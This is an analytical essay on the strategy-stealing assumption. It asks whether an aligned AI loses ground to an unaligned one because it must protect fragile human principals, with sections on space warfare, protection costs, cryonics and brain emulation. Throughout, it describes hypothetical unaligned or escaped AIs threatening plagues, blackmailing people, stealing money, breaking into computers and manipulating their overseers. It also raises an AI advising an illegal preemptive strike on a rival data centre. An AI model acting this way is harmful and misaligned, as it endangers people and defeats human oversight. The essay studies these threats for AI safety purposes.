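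Founders Pledge replies that making an asteroid miss Earth is much easier than making it hit. Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives slightly early or late will miss. But the defence works well only if somebody notices the attack early. If the defenders have ten years, a sideways push of two centimetres a second moves the asteroid about 6,300 kilometres, roughly Earth's radius. With one month left, they need about 2.5 metres a second, and Sagan and Ostro thought that a single push of more than about one metre a second would break the asteroid apart.

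An attacker would struggle to hide an asteroid that many countries were tracking. The Space Review points out that a spy inside the tracking organisation might conceal the asteroid's new orbit, and suggests having several independent organisations do the tracking. An asteroid is also a poor weapon for most purposes. It would harm allies on the target planet as well as enemies, it works only once, and the dispute may be over before it arrives. Founders Pledge thinks that someone who just wants to kill as many people as possible could do it more cheaply with disease.

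However, a defender can only push an asteroid away again if it has the technology ready. If Earth had followed Sagan and Ostro's advice while miners elsewhere learned to move asteroids, it might not be able to build a defence in time. Founders Pledge accepts that settling space could raise the risk. People on Mars would not suffer the damage that a strike did to Earth's climate, they would be closer to the main asteroid belt, and they could launch more cheaply because Mars has weaker gravity. Founders Pledge still expects them to prefer better weapons, such as lasers. That would make an asteroid attack less likely, but the lasers could still harm anyone within range.

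### Whether settled worlds would fight

In *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2020) argues that if humans settled several planets, the planets' governments would probably have no authority above them and a strong tendency towards total war, in which Earth would have many disadvantages. He recommends giving up large-scale settlement in favour of arms control and a space programme that serves Earth. According to the space-warfare scholar Bleddyn Bowen, Deudney also worries that rulers of a sealed settlement would tend towards despotism because their subjects could not live outside it.

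The Space Review's main objection is that Deudney doesn't compare these dangers with the dangers of staying on one planet, which independent settlements would reduce. It also objects that Deudney quantifies nothing and applies theories about countries with fixed borders to worlds whose distances from each other keep changing. Its suggestion that abundant energy and materials would make wars over resources obsolete is less convincing, because an unaligned AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible would never have enough of either.

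Émile Torres argues in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that settlers around other stars would change their bodies, languages and beliefs until the groups barely understood one another. Each group would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others could mistake its defences for preparations to attack. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

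Governments control this problem inside a country by punishing whoever attacks first. Torres thinks no government could do so between stars. A message to the planet Gliese 581 d takes about 20 years, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80. The threat of retaliation might not work either, because a victim with many neighbours might not know which one had attacked. *Colder wars* (Branwen, 2009) makes a similar argument about surprise attacks in space, where objects are hard to detect and could come from many directions.

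In his reply, Ćirković objects that Torres treats Mars, nearby stars and distant galaxies as one problem. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours. Delays between nearby stars are years or decades, comparable to those in ancient empires, which fought many wars but also governed distant provinces. Delays have some of the consequences Torres describes only at much greater distances.

Torres also mentioned weapons able to destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years or more and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. This is a good argument against the idea that a single enormous bomb could destroy a galaxy, but an attacker could kill a galaxy's inhabitants without moving its stars.

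An unaligned AI doesn't need aggression to start a war, only a use for what somebody else has. War is therefore possible even if Ćirković is right to doubt that minds that no longer evolve by natural selection would keep our aggression. A patient AI that wants paperclips could also build spaceships first and paperclips later, so it wouldn't necessarily lose to an AI that wants spaceships. Ćirković expects it to lose, and so expects pointless goals to die out. The strategy-stealing assumption also relies on agents with very different goals being able to gather resources in similar ways.

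### Attack between stars

The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.24 light-years away. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to get there. At that speed, one kilogram has about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, or roughly 100 kilotons of TNT, about seven times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Earth's atmosphere would probably make a one-kilogram projectile explode high above the ground, but a habitat in open space has only its own wall to protect it.

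If a defender sees the launch, the warning before a projectile arrives is

D(1/v − 1/c)

where D is the distance, v the projectile's speed and c the speed of light. The table applies this to an attack from Proxima Centauri. The warning is the longest possible, because the defender may not notice the launch.

| Speed | Travel time | Longest warning | Energy of one kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 42 years | 38 years | 0.1 megatons |
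| 50% | 8.5 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 megatons |
| 90% | 4.7 years | 5.7 months | 28 megatons |
| 99% | 4.3 years | 16 days | 131 megatons |
| Laser beam | 4.2 years | None | Not applicable |

A faster projectile gives its target less warning but takes more energy to launch. A power station producing 1.1 gigawatts, enough for Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, would need about five days to supply the kinetic energy of a one-kilogram projectile travelling at 10% of light speed, and more than three years at 90%. These times are minimums because real launchers would waste some energy.

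The defender can use far less energy than the attacker because it only has to make the projectile miss. Light pushes weakly on whatever absorbs it, so using it to give one kilogram a sideways speed of one metre a second takes about 300 million joules. That is still less than a millionth of the energy the attacker used to launch the slowest projectile in the table. A year later, the projectile would be about 32,000 kilometres off course, two and a half times Earth's width. Dust can also help the defender, because a projectile hitting a one-milligram grain at a tenth of light speed releases as much energy as 100 kilograms of TNT.

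These figures assume the defender can find the projectile and keep the beam on it. A small, cold object in the dark is hard to see. A steerable projectile can correct its course until its fuel runs out, and because it can use its own sensors to aim late in its flight, it is more dangerous than a laser to moving targets.

On 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presented AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two fully settled galaxies. Millidge concluded that a prepared defender would have a strong advantage, because the attacker has to send matter across millions of light-years while the defender already has factories, sensors and lasers in place. The defender would also have a very long time to prepare before an invasion fleet arrived.

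Invaders also have to slow down. A rocket travelling at 10% of the speed of light, with exhaust moving at 3%, would need about 27 tonnes of fuel to stop each tonne of ship. Its exhaust would point towards the defenders, which could spoil a surprise attack. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, also take seriously the idea that other star systems are easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settled one first might hold it for a very long time.

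Lasers are the main problem for this argument because their beams arrive without warning. But the attacker has to predict where the target will be. An attacker at Proxima Centauri sees the solar system as it was 4.24 years ago, and its beam takes another 4.24 years to arrive. In that time, a habitat that changed its speed by one metre a second could end up roughly 270,000 kilometres from its expected position, while a planet would still be where the attacker predicted.

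The attacker would also need an enormous mirror. Focusing infrared light on a spot 1,000 kilometres wide from as far away as Proxima Centauri would take a mirror about 100 kilometres across. Focusing it on an area the size of Earth from the Andromeda galaxy would take a mirror, or a group of smaller ones working together, about 4.5 million kilometres across, three times as wide as the Sun. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review, criticises several steps in Millidge's argument but accepts that his conclusion may still be correct.

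Defenders have less of an advantage between neighbouring stars than between galaxies, because an attacker's information about them is years old instead of millions of years old. They also have to prepare. Millidge's ideal defender removes fuel from its stars and spreads its population over billions of moving habitats. Wiblin notes that humanity is currently in the opposite position, with everyone on one planet whose orbit anyone could predict. A young settlement with a few domes on Mars would not be much harder to find.

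### Weapons that spread without limit

The argument so far has assumed that an attacker must use resources for every target it destroys. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about weapons that would need to be released only once. A self-replicating machine could travel to a star, build copies of itself from local material and send them to attack other stars. A weapon might instead trigger vacuum decay, a change of empty space to a more stable state that some theories in physics allow. A bubble of the new state would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

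If such weapons exist, more settlements mean more people who could release one. Let q be the chance that a given star system does so in a century, and suppose the chance is constant and independent for each of N systems. The chance of at least one release in t centuries is

1 − (1 − q)^(Nt)

With q at one in a billion, 100 settled systems have about a one-in-a-million chance of a release in 1,000 years. A hundred million systems have a 63% chance in the same time, and more than 99% in 5,000 years. In the redundancy formula, extra sites reduced the danger from ordinary attacks, but here each extra site also raises c, the chance of a cause that destroys them all.

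The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on q being above zero. According to one reply to Stone, most of these threats either could be defended against or need doubtful physics. Stone guessed a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible, and a 75% chance that self-replicating machines, which are almost certainly possible, could end a civilisation spread across a galaxy. Stone admits in the essay that most people consulted on the question did not expect attack to have the advantage in space. Stone has since come to think that physics favours the defender, but remains worried about weapons that no defence could stop.

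Self-replicating machines would be most dangerous in empty star systems, where they could multiply undisturbed. In a settled system, the first few would have to survive among residents who already had factories and weapons. So an unaligned AI that reached many empty systems first could become very hard to remove, even if people and their AIs had more resources at the start.

The formula also treats every star system as an independent decision-maker. A commenter on Stone's essay argues that superintelligent AI will almost certainly come before interstellar settlement and could stop anyone under its control from building such weapons. If copies of one well-behaved AI ran every system, adding systems might barely raise the risk. But a flaw shared by all the copies could cause a disaster in every system, and if the AI were unaligned, people would already have lost control.

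Vacuum decay would kill machines as surely as people and leave no resources for anyone. It therefore raises the total risk without making people more fragile than digital agents. An AI that wanted paperclips would have no reason to cause it, although it might threaten to. However, an AI could build self-replicating machines that attack only people's settlements.

### People in habitats, software in small bodies

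Digital agents can use the defender's advantages in space much better than people can. Small computers can scatter and change course, but a habitat is large, warm and heavy. Based on Turyshev's figure for shielding against cosmic rays on Mars, a habitat with 1,000 square metres of outer wall would carry 6,300 tonnes of shielding. Changing the habitat's speed would take at least 1,000 times as much fuel as the same change for a six-tonne satellite. Burying a town removes the need to carry shielding and protects it from small fragments, but also fixes its location permanently.

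A small hole is also much more serious for people than for computers. Air escapes into a vacuum at about two cubic metres a second through a hole ten centimetres square. A habitat with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres would lose nearly two-thirds of its air in about eight minutes unless somebody patched the hole or closed an inner door. A computer designed for vacuum can keep working with a hole in its case, as long as the projectile missed the important parts.

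Nuclear weapons would widen the difference. Space has no air to carry a blast wave or absorb radiation, so the radiation dose falls with the square of the distance. The Google chip in the proton beam kept working after 33 times the dose that kills about half of untreated people. If an explosion gave people that lethal dose, similar chips with the same shielding could be nearly six times closer before their dose exceeded what the Google chip survived. This estimate is rough because bomb radiation differs from a proton beam, and heat or an electrical pulse might destroy the machine first.

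Software is also easier to spread across many targets. Ten missiles that each have an independent 90% chance of success would almost certainly destroy a habitat of 1,000 people. A thousand such missiles fired at 10,000 separate computers would leave at least 9,000 intact. An attacker can look for the heat of running chips, but a copy of the weights can drift on a cold, unpowered disk until somebody collects it.

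Scattering has disadvantages for software too. Agents a light-minute apart wait at least two minutes for an answer, so a widely scattered group reasons together more slowly. Copies that accept messages from one another can pass on malicious software at the speed of light. The agents also depend on chip factories, which are at least as large, hot and hard to move as a habitat.

An aligned AI could scatter its own software in the same way, but the people it serves would still live in a few crowded habitats. Deterrence by retaliation works badly against an opponent that has nothing comparable to lose, even when everyone knows who attacked. The aligned AI would instead have to threaten the enemy's future growth or its factories, which it would first have to find.

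*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* raises the further problem that aligned AIs may answer to companies, police forces or governments that have no mandate to settle space, while a hostile AI can go anywhere. If it gathered enough energy and material in space, Earth's defenders could fall behind without losing a battle. They might still win if they acted early, because a half-built power station or laser in space is large, fragile and easy to hit. But they would have to watch the whole solar system and attack an AI that may not yet have harmed anyone.

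## What protecting people costs an aligned AI in a conflict

Suppose an aligned AI and an unaligned AI are equally clever and control equal shares of the world's factories, computers and money. According to the fragile-principal argument, the unaligned AI would still gain more influence:

- The aligned AI has to keep its principals alive.
- The unaligned AI has nobody to keep alive.
- People are easier to harm than machines.
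- The aligned AI must therefore spend resources on protection that its rival can spend on growth, or leave its principals open to attack.

If this is right, equal resources don't give equal influence, and the strategy-stealing assumption fails even though people have solved alignment.

### Whether the premises hold

An AI that let its principals die might lose most of the reason for having their resources, even if it kept all those resources. Flexible influence is useful only to people who can still decide how to use it. Some people would give their lives for a cause, and an AI could follow their wishes after they died, as an executor follows a will, but a will covers only what its author thought of.

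The number of people an aligned AI has to protect depends on who its principals are and whom they care about. An AI that serves a dictator who cares about nobody else has one person to protect, and a single bunker might be enough, while an AI that serves a democratic government has millions to protect. A ruler who was losing the conflict could make the AI's task easier by caring about fewer people.

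An unaligned AI may also have something fragile to protect. If it values its own memories, it has to protect them as well as its weights. If it wants paperclips in the long run, it has to ensure that every more capable AI it builds wants them too. It could fail at this and lose control of the future without anyone attacking it. These weaknesses depend on what the AI wants, whereas every human principal needs air and food.

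People are clearly more vulnerable than AIs to disease, but not to blackouts. An aligned AI and an AI it is fighting may also depend on the same power grid and the people who run it. The argument that protecting people puts the aligned AI at a disadvantage is therefore much stronger when the opposing AI is self-sufficient.

### The cost of protection

Suppose the aligned side controls a share a of the world's resources, the unaligned AI controls a share u, and the aligned side spends a fraction d of what it has on protecting people. It has (1 − d)a left to compete with, so its share of the resources competing for influence is

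(1 − d)a / ((1 − d)a + u)

The table gives this share for three starting positions.

| Fraction spent on protection | Aligned side starts with 99% | Starts with 90% | Starts with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 89.0% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 81.8% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 47.4% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 49.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |

A side that starts with 99% of the resources can use up half of them and lose only about one percentage point of its share, while a side that starts level would fall to a third. The humans in Christiano's example could therefore bear the losses from protecting people, but those losses could be ruinous for people who had already lost most of their lead.

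The real fraction of resources needed to protect people may be fairly small. At the prices given earlier, respirators for everyone would cost $4 billion to $24 billion a year, at most about 0.02% of the world's roughly $120 trillion annual output. Gas-fed food factories at $1,500 a person would cost $12 trillion, or a tenth of one year's output. Few countries have as much gas as the United States, so the food would probably cost more than this.

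How long the spending lasts also matters, because the money could otherwise have built more factories. Suppose an economy doubles every year if its owner reinvests everything, and spending a fraction d on protection slows its growth rate by the same fraction. A lead of 99 to 1 over a rival that reinvests everything then disappears after about 6.6/d years. That is 66 years if protection takes 10% of income and 13 years if it takes half.

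Growth makes a fixed cost easier to bear, because eight billion people need the same number of masks and meals however rich their AIs become. If that cost starts at 10% of income and never rises, the aligned side ends up with 90% of the resources it would otherwise have had, and its share settles at 98.9%. An aligned AI should therefore worry less about a large one-time cost than about one that grows with the economy.

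An enemy could try to raise the cost of protecting people by inventing new weapons. In Snyder-Beattie's smallpox example, the defender spent 10,000 times as much as an attacker might need. At that ratio, an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources could force the other side to spend everything it had by spending a hundredth of its own. However, that ratio is for a vaccine. Masks and filters can each block more than one germ, so a second germ need not double their cost. To keep the total cost bounded, the defender would have to find more defences like these.

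### The risk of losing everyone

The formula leaves out the chance that protection fails. An AI that loses 90% of its machines can build more, but it can't replace its principals. If k is the chance that an attack kills them all despite the protection, the aligned side's expected share is (1 − k) times the figure in the table.

Wealth still helps, because it can buy a lower k. Suppose a side could cut k from 10% to 1% by spending 90% of its wealth instead of 10%. If it started with a 99% share, its expected share would rise from 89.0% to 89.9%, a slight gain even after this enormous expense. If it started with a 50% share, its expected share would fall from 42.6% to 9.0%, so it would have to accept the higher risk or give up most of its influence. This calculation counts deaths only as lost influence and leaves out people's other reasons to stay alive.

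Some risk would remain however much was spent on protection, and an unaligned AI could exploit it by making threats, without attacking. Suppose people hold 98% of the resources, and a threatened plague would have a 20% chance of killing them all. If they refuse the AI's demand, they can expect to keep about 78% on average. They would therefore do better to give up anything less than about 20 percentage points, provided that the threat is real and no other follows. But if they give in once, the AI has every reason to make another demand. If people gave up a tenth of their remaining resources each time, they would have only 12% of what they started with after 20 demands.

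Refusing every demand is a better policy if the AI making the threat would lose by carrying it out. The aligned AIs would survive a plague, and in Christiano's example they would still run most of the world's machines. Their principals could leave orders for them to destroy whoever released it. Each British prime minister similarly leaves handwritten letters aboard the country's nuclear submarines, telling the commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

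Orders like these could deter an AI that expected to lose its 1%. If deterrence failed, they would not save anyone, and very powerful AIs would be acting with nobody alive to correct their mistakes.

### Why aligned AIs might fail to defend the world

A majority can prevent an attack without copying it. Humans with 99% of the world's resources could, for example, inspect data centres, guard chip factories and check DNA orders. This is probably the best reply to the fragile-principal argument. The strategy-stealing assumption would still be false for plagues, but that might do little harm if the majority could find and disarm anyone preparing one.

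In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, considers what happens if careful developers build a trustworthy AGI and someone careless later builds one that escapes control. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Byrnes is pessimistic about whether the trustworthy AGI would protect everybody, and he gives reasons for his doubt.

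Part of his reasoning is that destruction is generally easier than defence. A defender has to protect people, crops, water and power stations, while an attacker can attack whichever is weakest. If defenders had a 95% chance of success in each of five independent areas, they would have only a 77% chance of succeeding in all of them.

Byrnes also thinks that the people in charge of a trustworthy AI would hold it back. Suppose it tells its owner, a company, that the safest course is to disable a rival's data centre abroad before a new model finishes training. The company can't easily check the advice, following it would be a crime and perhaps an act of war, and the rival hasn't hurt anyone yet. A decent company would probably refuse, and a cautious one might never give an AI the access needed for such an attack. By contrast, an AI outside human control can steal money, break into computers and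 blackmail people without asking permission.

Obeying the law also has advantages. A lawful AI can ask banks to freeze an account or power companies to cut off a building, and it can explain openly why it needs help. An AI in hiding has to avoid these organisations. Governments could also settle some permissions beforehand, such as when inspectors may enter a data centre. Byrnes's argument is most convincing if nobody has prepared and the attack is the first clear evidence of danger.

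His reasons would apply even if people were hard to kill, since laws and distrust would still slow down their AIs. But the delay is more harmful because people are easy to kill. If an escaped AI could do nothing worse than steal some factories, the majority could reasonably wait for proof.

### Isolating the principals

An aligned AI could lighten the burden by protecting a few people very well. For example, it could keep small groups of its principals in sealed shelters on several continents. This would take a tiny fraction of the resources needed to protect eight billion people, and would make it much harder for one attack to leave the AI without instructions. The United States takes a similar precaution during the president's State of the Union address, when a cabinet member stays away so that someone could take over if an attack killed everyone in the room.

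Sheltering a few hundred people would do little about threats, because an unaligned AI could instead threaten the friends and relatives they presumably have outside. If everyone outside then died, those few hundred people would control resources that had belonged to billions who had perhaps never agreed to it. The people in the shelters would also learn about the world mainly through their AI, so they would struggle to notice if it was mistaken or lying.

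Isolating everyone would avoid choosing between people, but would mean years behind filters, with few visits and little travel. Vitalik Buterin suggests alternatives, which he describes as going "full science fiction". People might have microscopic filters inside their noses and mouths, and an automatic system might tune their immune systems against each new pathogen as soon as it was discovered. They could then move around freely, but they would have to accept frequent changes to their bodies that they had no time to study, and anyone who took over the system could use it as a weapon.

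### Storing people for later revival

Christiano considers the more drastic option of storing people safely until the conflict is over and then reviving them. He thinks this could work but would be very unwelcome. A stored person needs no food or clean air, and germs can't grow at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

Nobody can yet do this. Cryonics companies replace much of the body's water with a kind of antifreeze, so that the tissue hardens like glass instead of filling with ice crystals, and then cool the body to around that temperature. But no one has ever revived a person or any other mammal from such storage. The best results are with small parts of the body. In 2023 a team in Minnesota rewarmed rat kidneys stored for up to 100 days and transplanted them successfully, and in 2025 a German group reported that thin slices of mouse brain had recovered their electrical activity.

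Tomorrow.bio, a cryonics company, offers to preserve its customers only after legal death, in a state from which future medicine "might be able to revive" them. This wouldn't help a healthy person avoid a plague, and under present law a doctor who preserved a healthy person would be killing them.

*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) surveyed 334 American doctors in October 2025. The doctors gave a median 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions would keep enough information in the brain for a future revival. About 28% found the idea plausible and 47% found it implausible. If a patient had chosen both preservation and medically assisted death, 44% would support starting preservation before the heart stopped and 29% would oppose it.

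The 25.5% is a guess by people who mostly treat living patients, and those who already knew more about preservation gave higher answers. It is only the chance that the information survives. The chance of revival must be lower, because somebody would still have to invent a way to revive the person and choose to use it. Storage makes sense for a healthy person only if their chance of revival is higher than their chance of living through the conflict.

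Storage sites for frozen people would also have weaknesses. "Ewiges Leben zum Preis eines Hauses", in the *Walsroder Zeitung*, describes a building in Arizona with dozens of steel cylinders, each nearly three metres tall. They use no electricity, but someone has to top up the liquid nitrogen once a week. At four bodies to a cylinder, eight billion people would fill two billion cylinders. An enemy could kill the people inside, who can't move, by breaking the cylinders or stopping the nitrogen deliveries, without needing a pathogen. Some craters near the Moon's poles never see the Sun and stay colder than liquid nitrogen, so bodies there might need no refills, but someone would first have to transport them there.

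People in storage can't change their minds or correct an AI that has misunderstood them. Whoever decides when it is safe to wake them has complete power over them and could always find a reason to wait longer. Waking a different group every few years would give some people a chance to check on the AI, though an enemy could then threaten that group. Anyone who refused storage would remain exposed, and storing them by force would take away the freedom the AI was supposed to protect.

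### Preserving and emulating brains

Some proposals try to save only the information in the brain. Chemicals such as aldehydes can preserve the brain's fine structure, but they also kill it permanently, so a preserved brain could "wake up" only if someone scanned it and ran a copy on a computer. Until then, it would be like a model file with no chips to run it. It is also uncertain what a preserved brain would have to contain. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) points out that it is hard to say exactly where an early memory is stored.

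The running copy would be a whole-brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary.

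The example also shows a problem with an easier way to reduce the burden, in which an aligned AI keeps a model of what its principals want and consults it after they die. Such a model might answer ordinary questions correctly, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to fail on decisions about the long-run future, which would be unlike anything in the records.

The most advanced emulation work is on insects. Researchers have complete maps of the neurons and connections in the fruit fly's brain, including the male brain announced in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a software copy that Eon Systems made from one such map in March 2026. The copy has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, and it controls a simulated body that walks, turns and cleans its antennae.

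The virtual fly can't form memories, because the strengths of its connections never change. On Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for rating brain models, such a network is at the simulation end for learning, even if its wiring is accurate. A human emulation with the same defect could perhaps say what the person wanted on the day of the scan, but it couldn't think further and reach a new view.

Present methods are far from able to emulate a human brain. The largest piece mapped at the level of single connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

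The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Two more 165-fold drops would bring the cost to about $320 million a person.

Running the copy would be expensive too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons needed no more than that, emulating one person would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, roughly 800 to 1,700 times as much as Kimi K3. That would fill about 4,500 to 9,000 of today's largest AI chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each. By NVIDIA's figures, the same chips could serve more than 250,000 ordinary AI agents. Emulating eight billion people this way would take tens of trillions of chips,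 so for a long time emulation could protect only a few people.

*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It is still uncertain whether this is feasible or useful. A model that learned to predict brain recordings could be valuable in medicine and still be only a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, without any particular person's memories.

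If brain emulation worked, it would remove much of the difference in vulnerability between humans and AIs. An emulated person would be immune to disease, and an AI could keep copies on several continents and restore one from a backup. Buterin's science-fiction list includes uploading the brain and replacing the body with a robot. But mapping every connection currently requires slicing up a dead brain, so people would have to give up their bodies before they knew whether the copy was faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues leave aside whether an emulation would be conscious or preserve someone's personality, which many people would want to know before agreeing.

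Emulation would make people harder to kill but much easier to tamper with, because an emulated person would depend entirely on whoever ran the computer. The operator could pause them, edit their memories, or make a thousand copies of them and ask each one to vote. Someone who stole the emulation's file could do the same in private.

### Manipulating a principal

An unaligned AI might not need to kill anyone if it could change what people want or believe. Christiano treats manipulation as a concern parallel to human fragility. An aligned AI has to protect the people it serves from lies, blackmail and very skilful persuasion as well as from germs, while an AI that wants paperclips serves no one whom an opponent could manipulate.

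Tampering with an AI's weights is the nearest equivalent to manipulating a person, but it is easier to detect. An operator can compute a short number called a hash from the weight file, and changing even a single bit almost certainly changes the hash. If the hash doesn't match the original, the operator can replace the file with a clean copy. There is no comparable way to check whether a person's values have been altered or to restore their earlier opinions.

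A correct hash proves only that the file is unchanged, not that it was free of flaws to begin with. Misleading text can still deceive a running copy with perfect weights. The operator can restart that copy without the text, but no one can erase an argument from a person's memory.

An AI could shield its principals by filtering everything they read and hear, but people also change their minds for good reasons, and Christiano wants them to be able to work out what they value. Blocking every persuasive argument would stop them from learning, and letting through only the arguments the AI approved of would give the AI a powerful way to manipulate them.

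People can also harm their own interests when no enemy interferes. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai argued that human users make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. If an aligned AI goes along with those mistakes because it accepts human correction, it will compete badly, especially against unaligned AIs that exploit the mistakes. People may also not understand a rival's subtler strategies well enough to approve copying them.

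Christiano replied that he has in mind an instruction something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which is broader than an order to start a car company. The AI could choose the strategy itself, while the person stayed in control. In the same discussion, the commenter Issa Rice distinguished plans that a person can understand unaided from plans that a person can only evaluate with other AIs' help. That help would let people approve much cleverer plans, but a manipulator might then be able to win a person's approval just by corrupting the AIs that help evaluate them.

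Christiano was also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Requiring several people to agree would make this less likely. If each member of a council of nine had an independent 10% chance of being fooled, the chance that a majority were fooled would be about 0.09%. But if all nine heard the same convincing lie, their errors would not be independent, and the chance could be close to 10%. The council would also survive the death of any one member.
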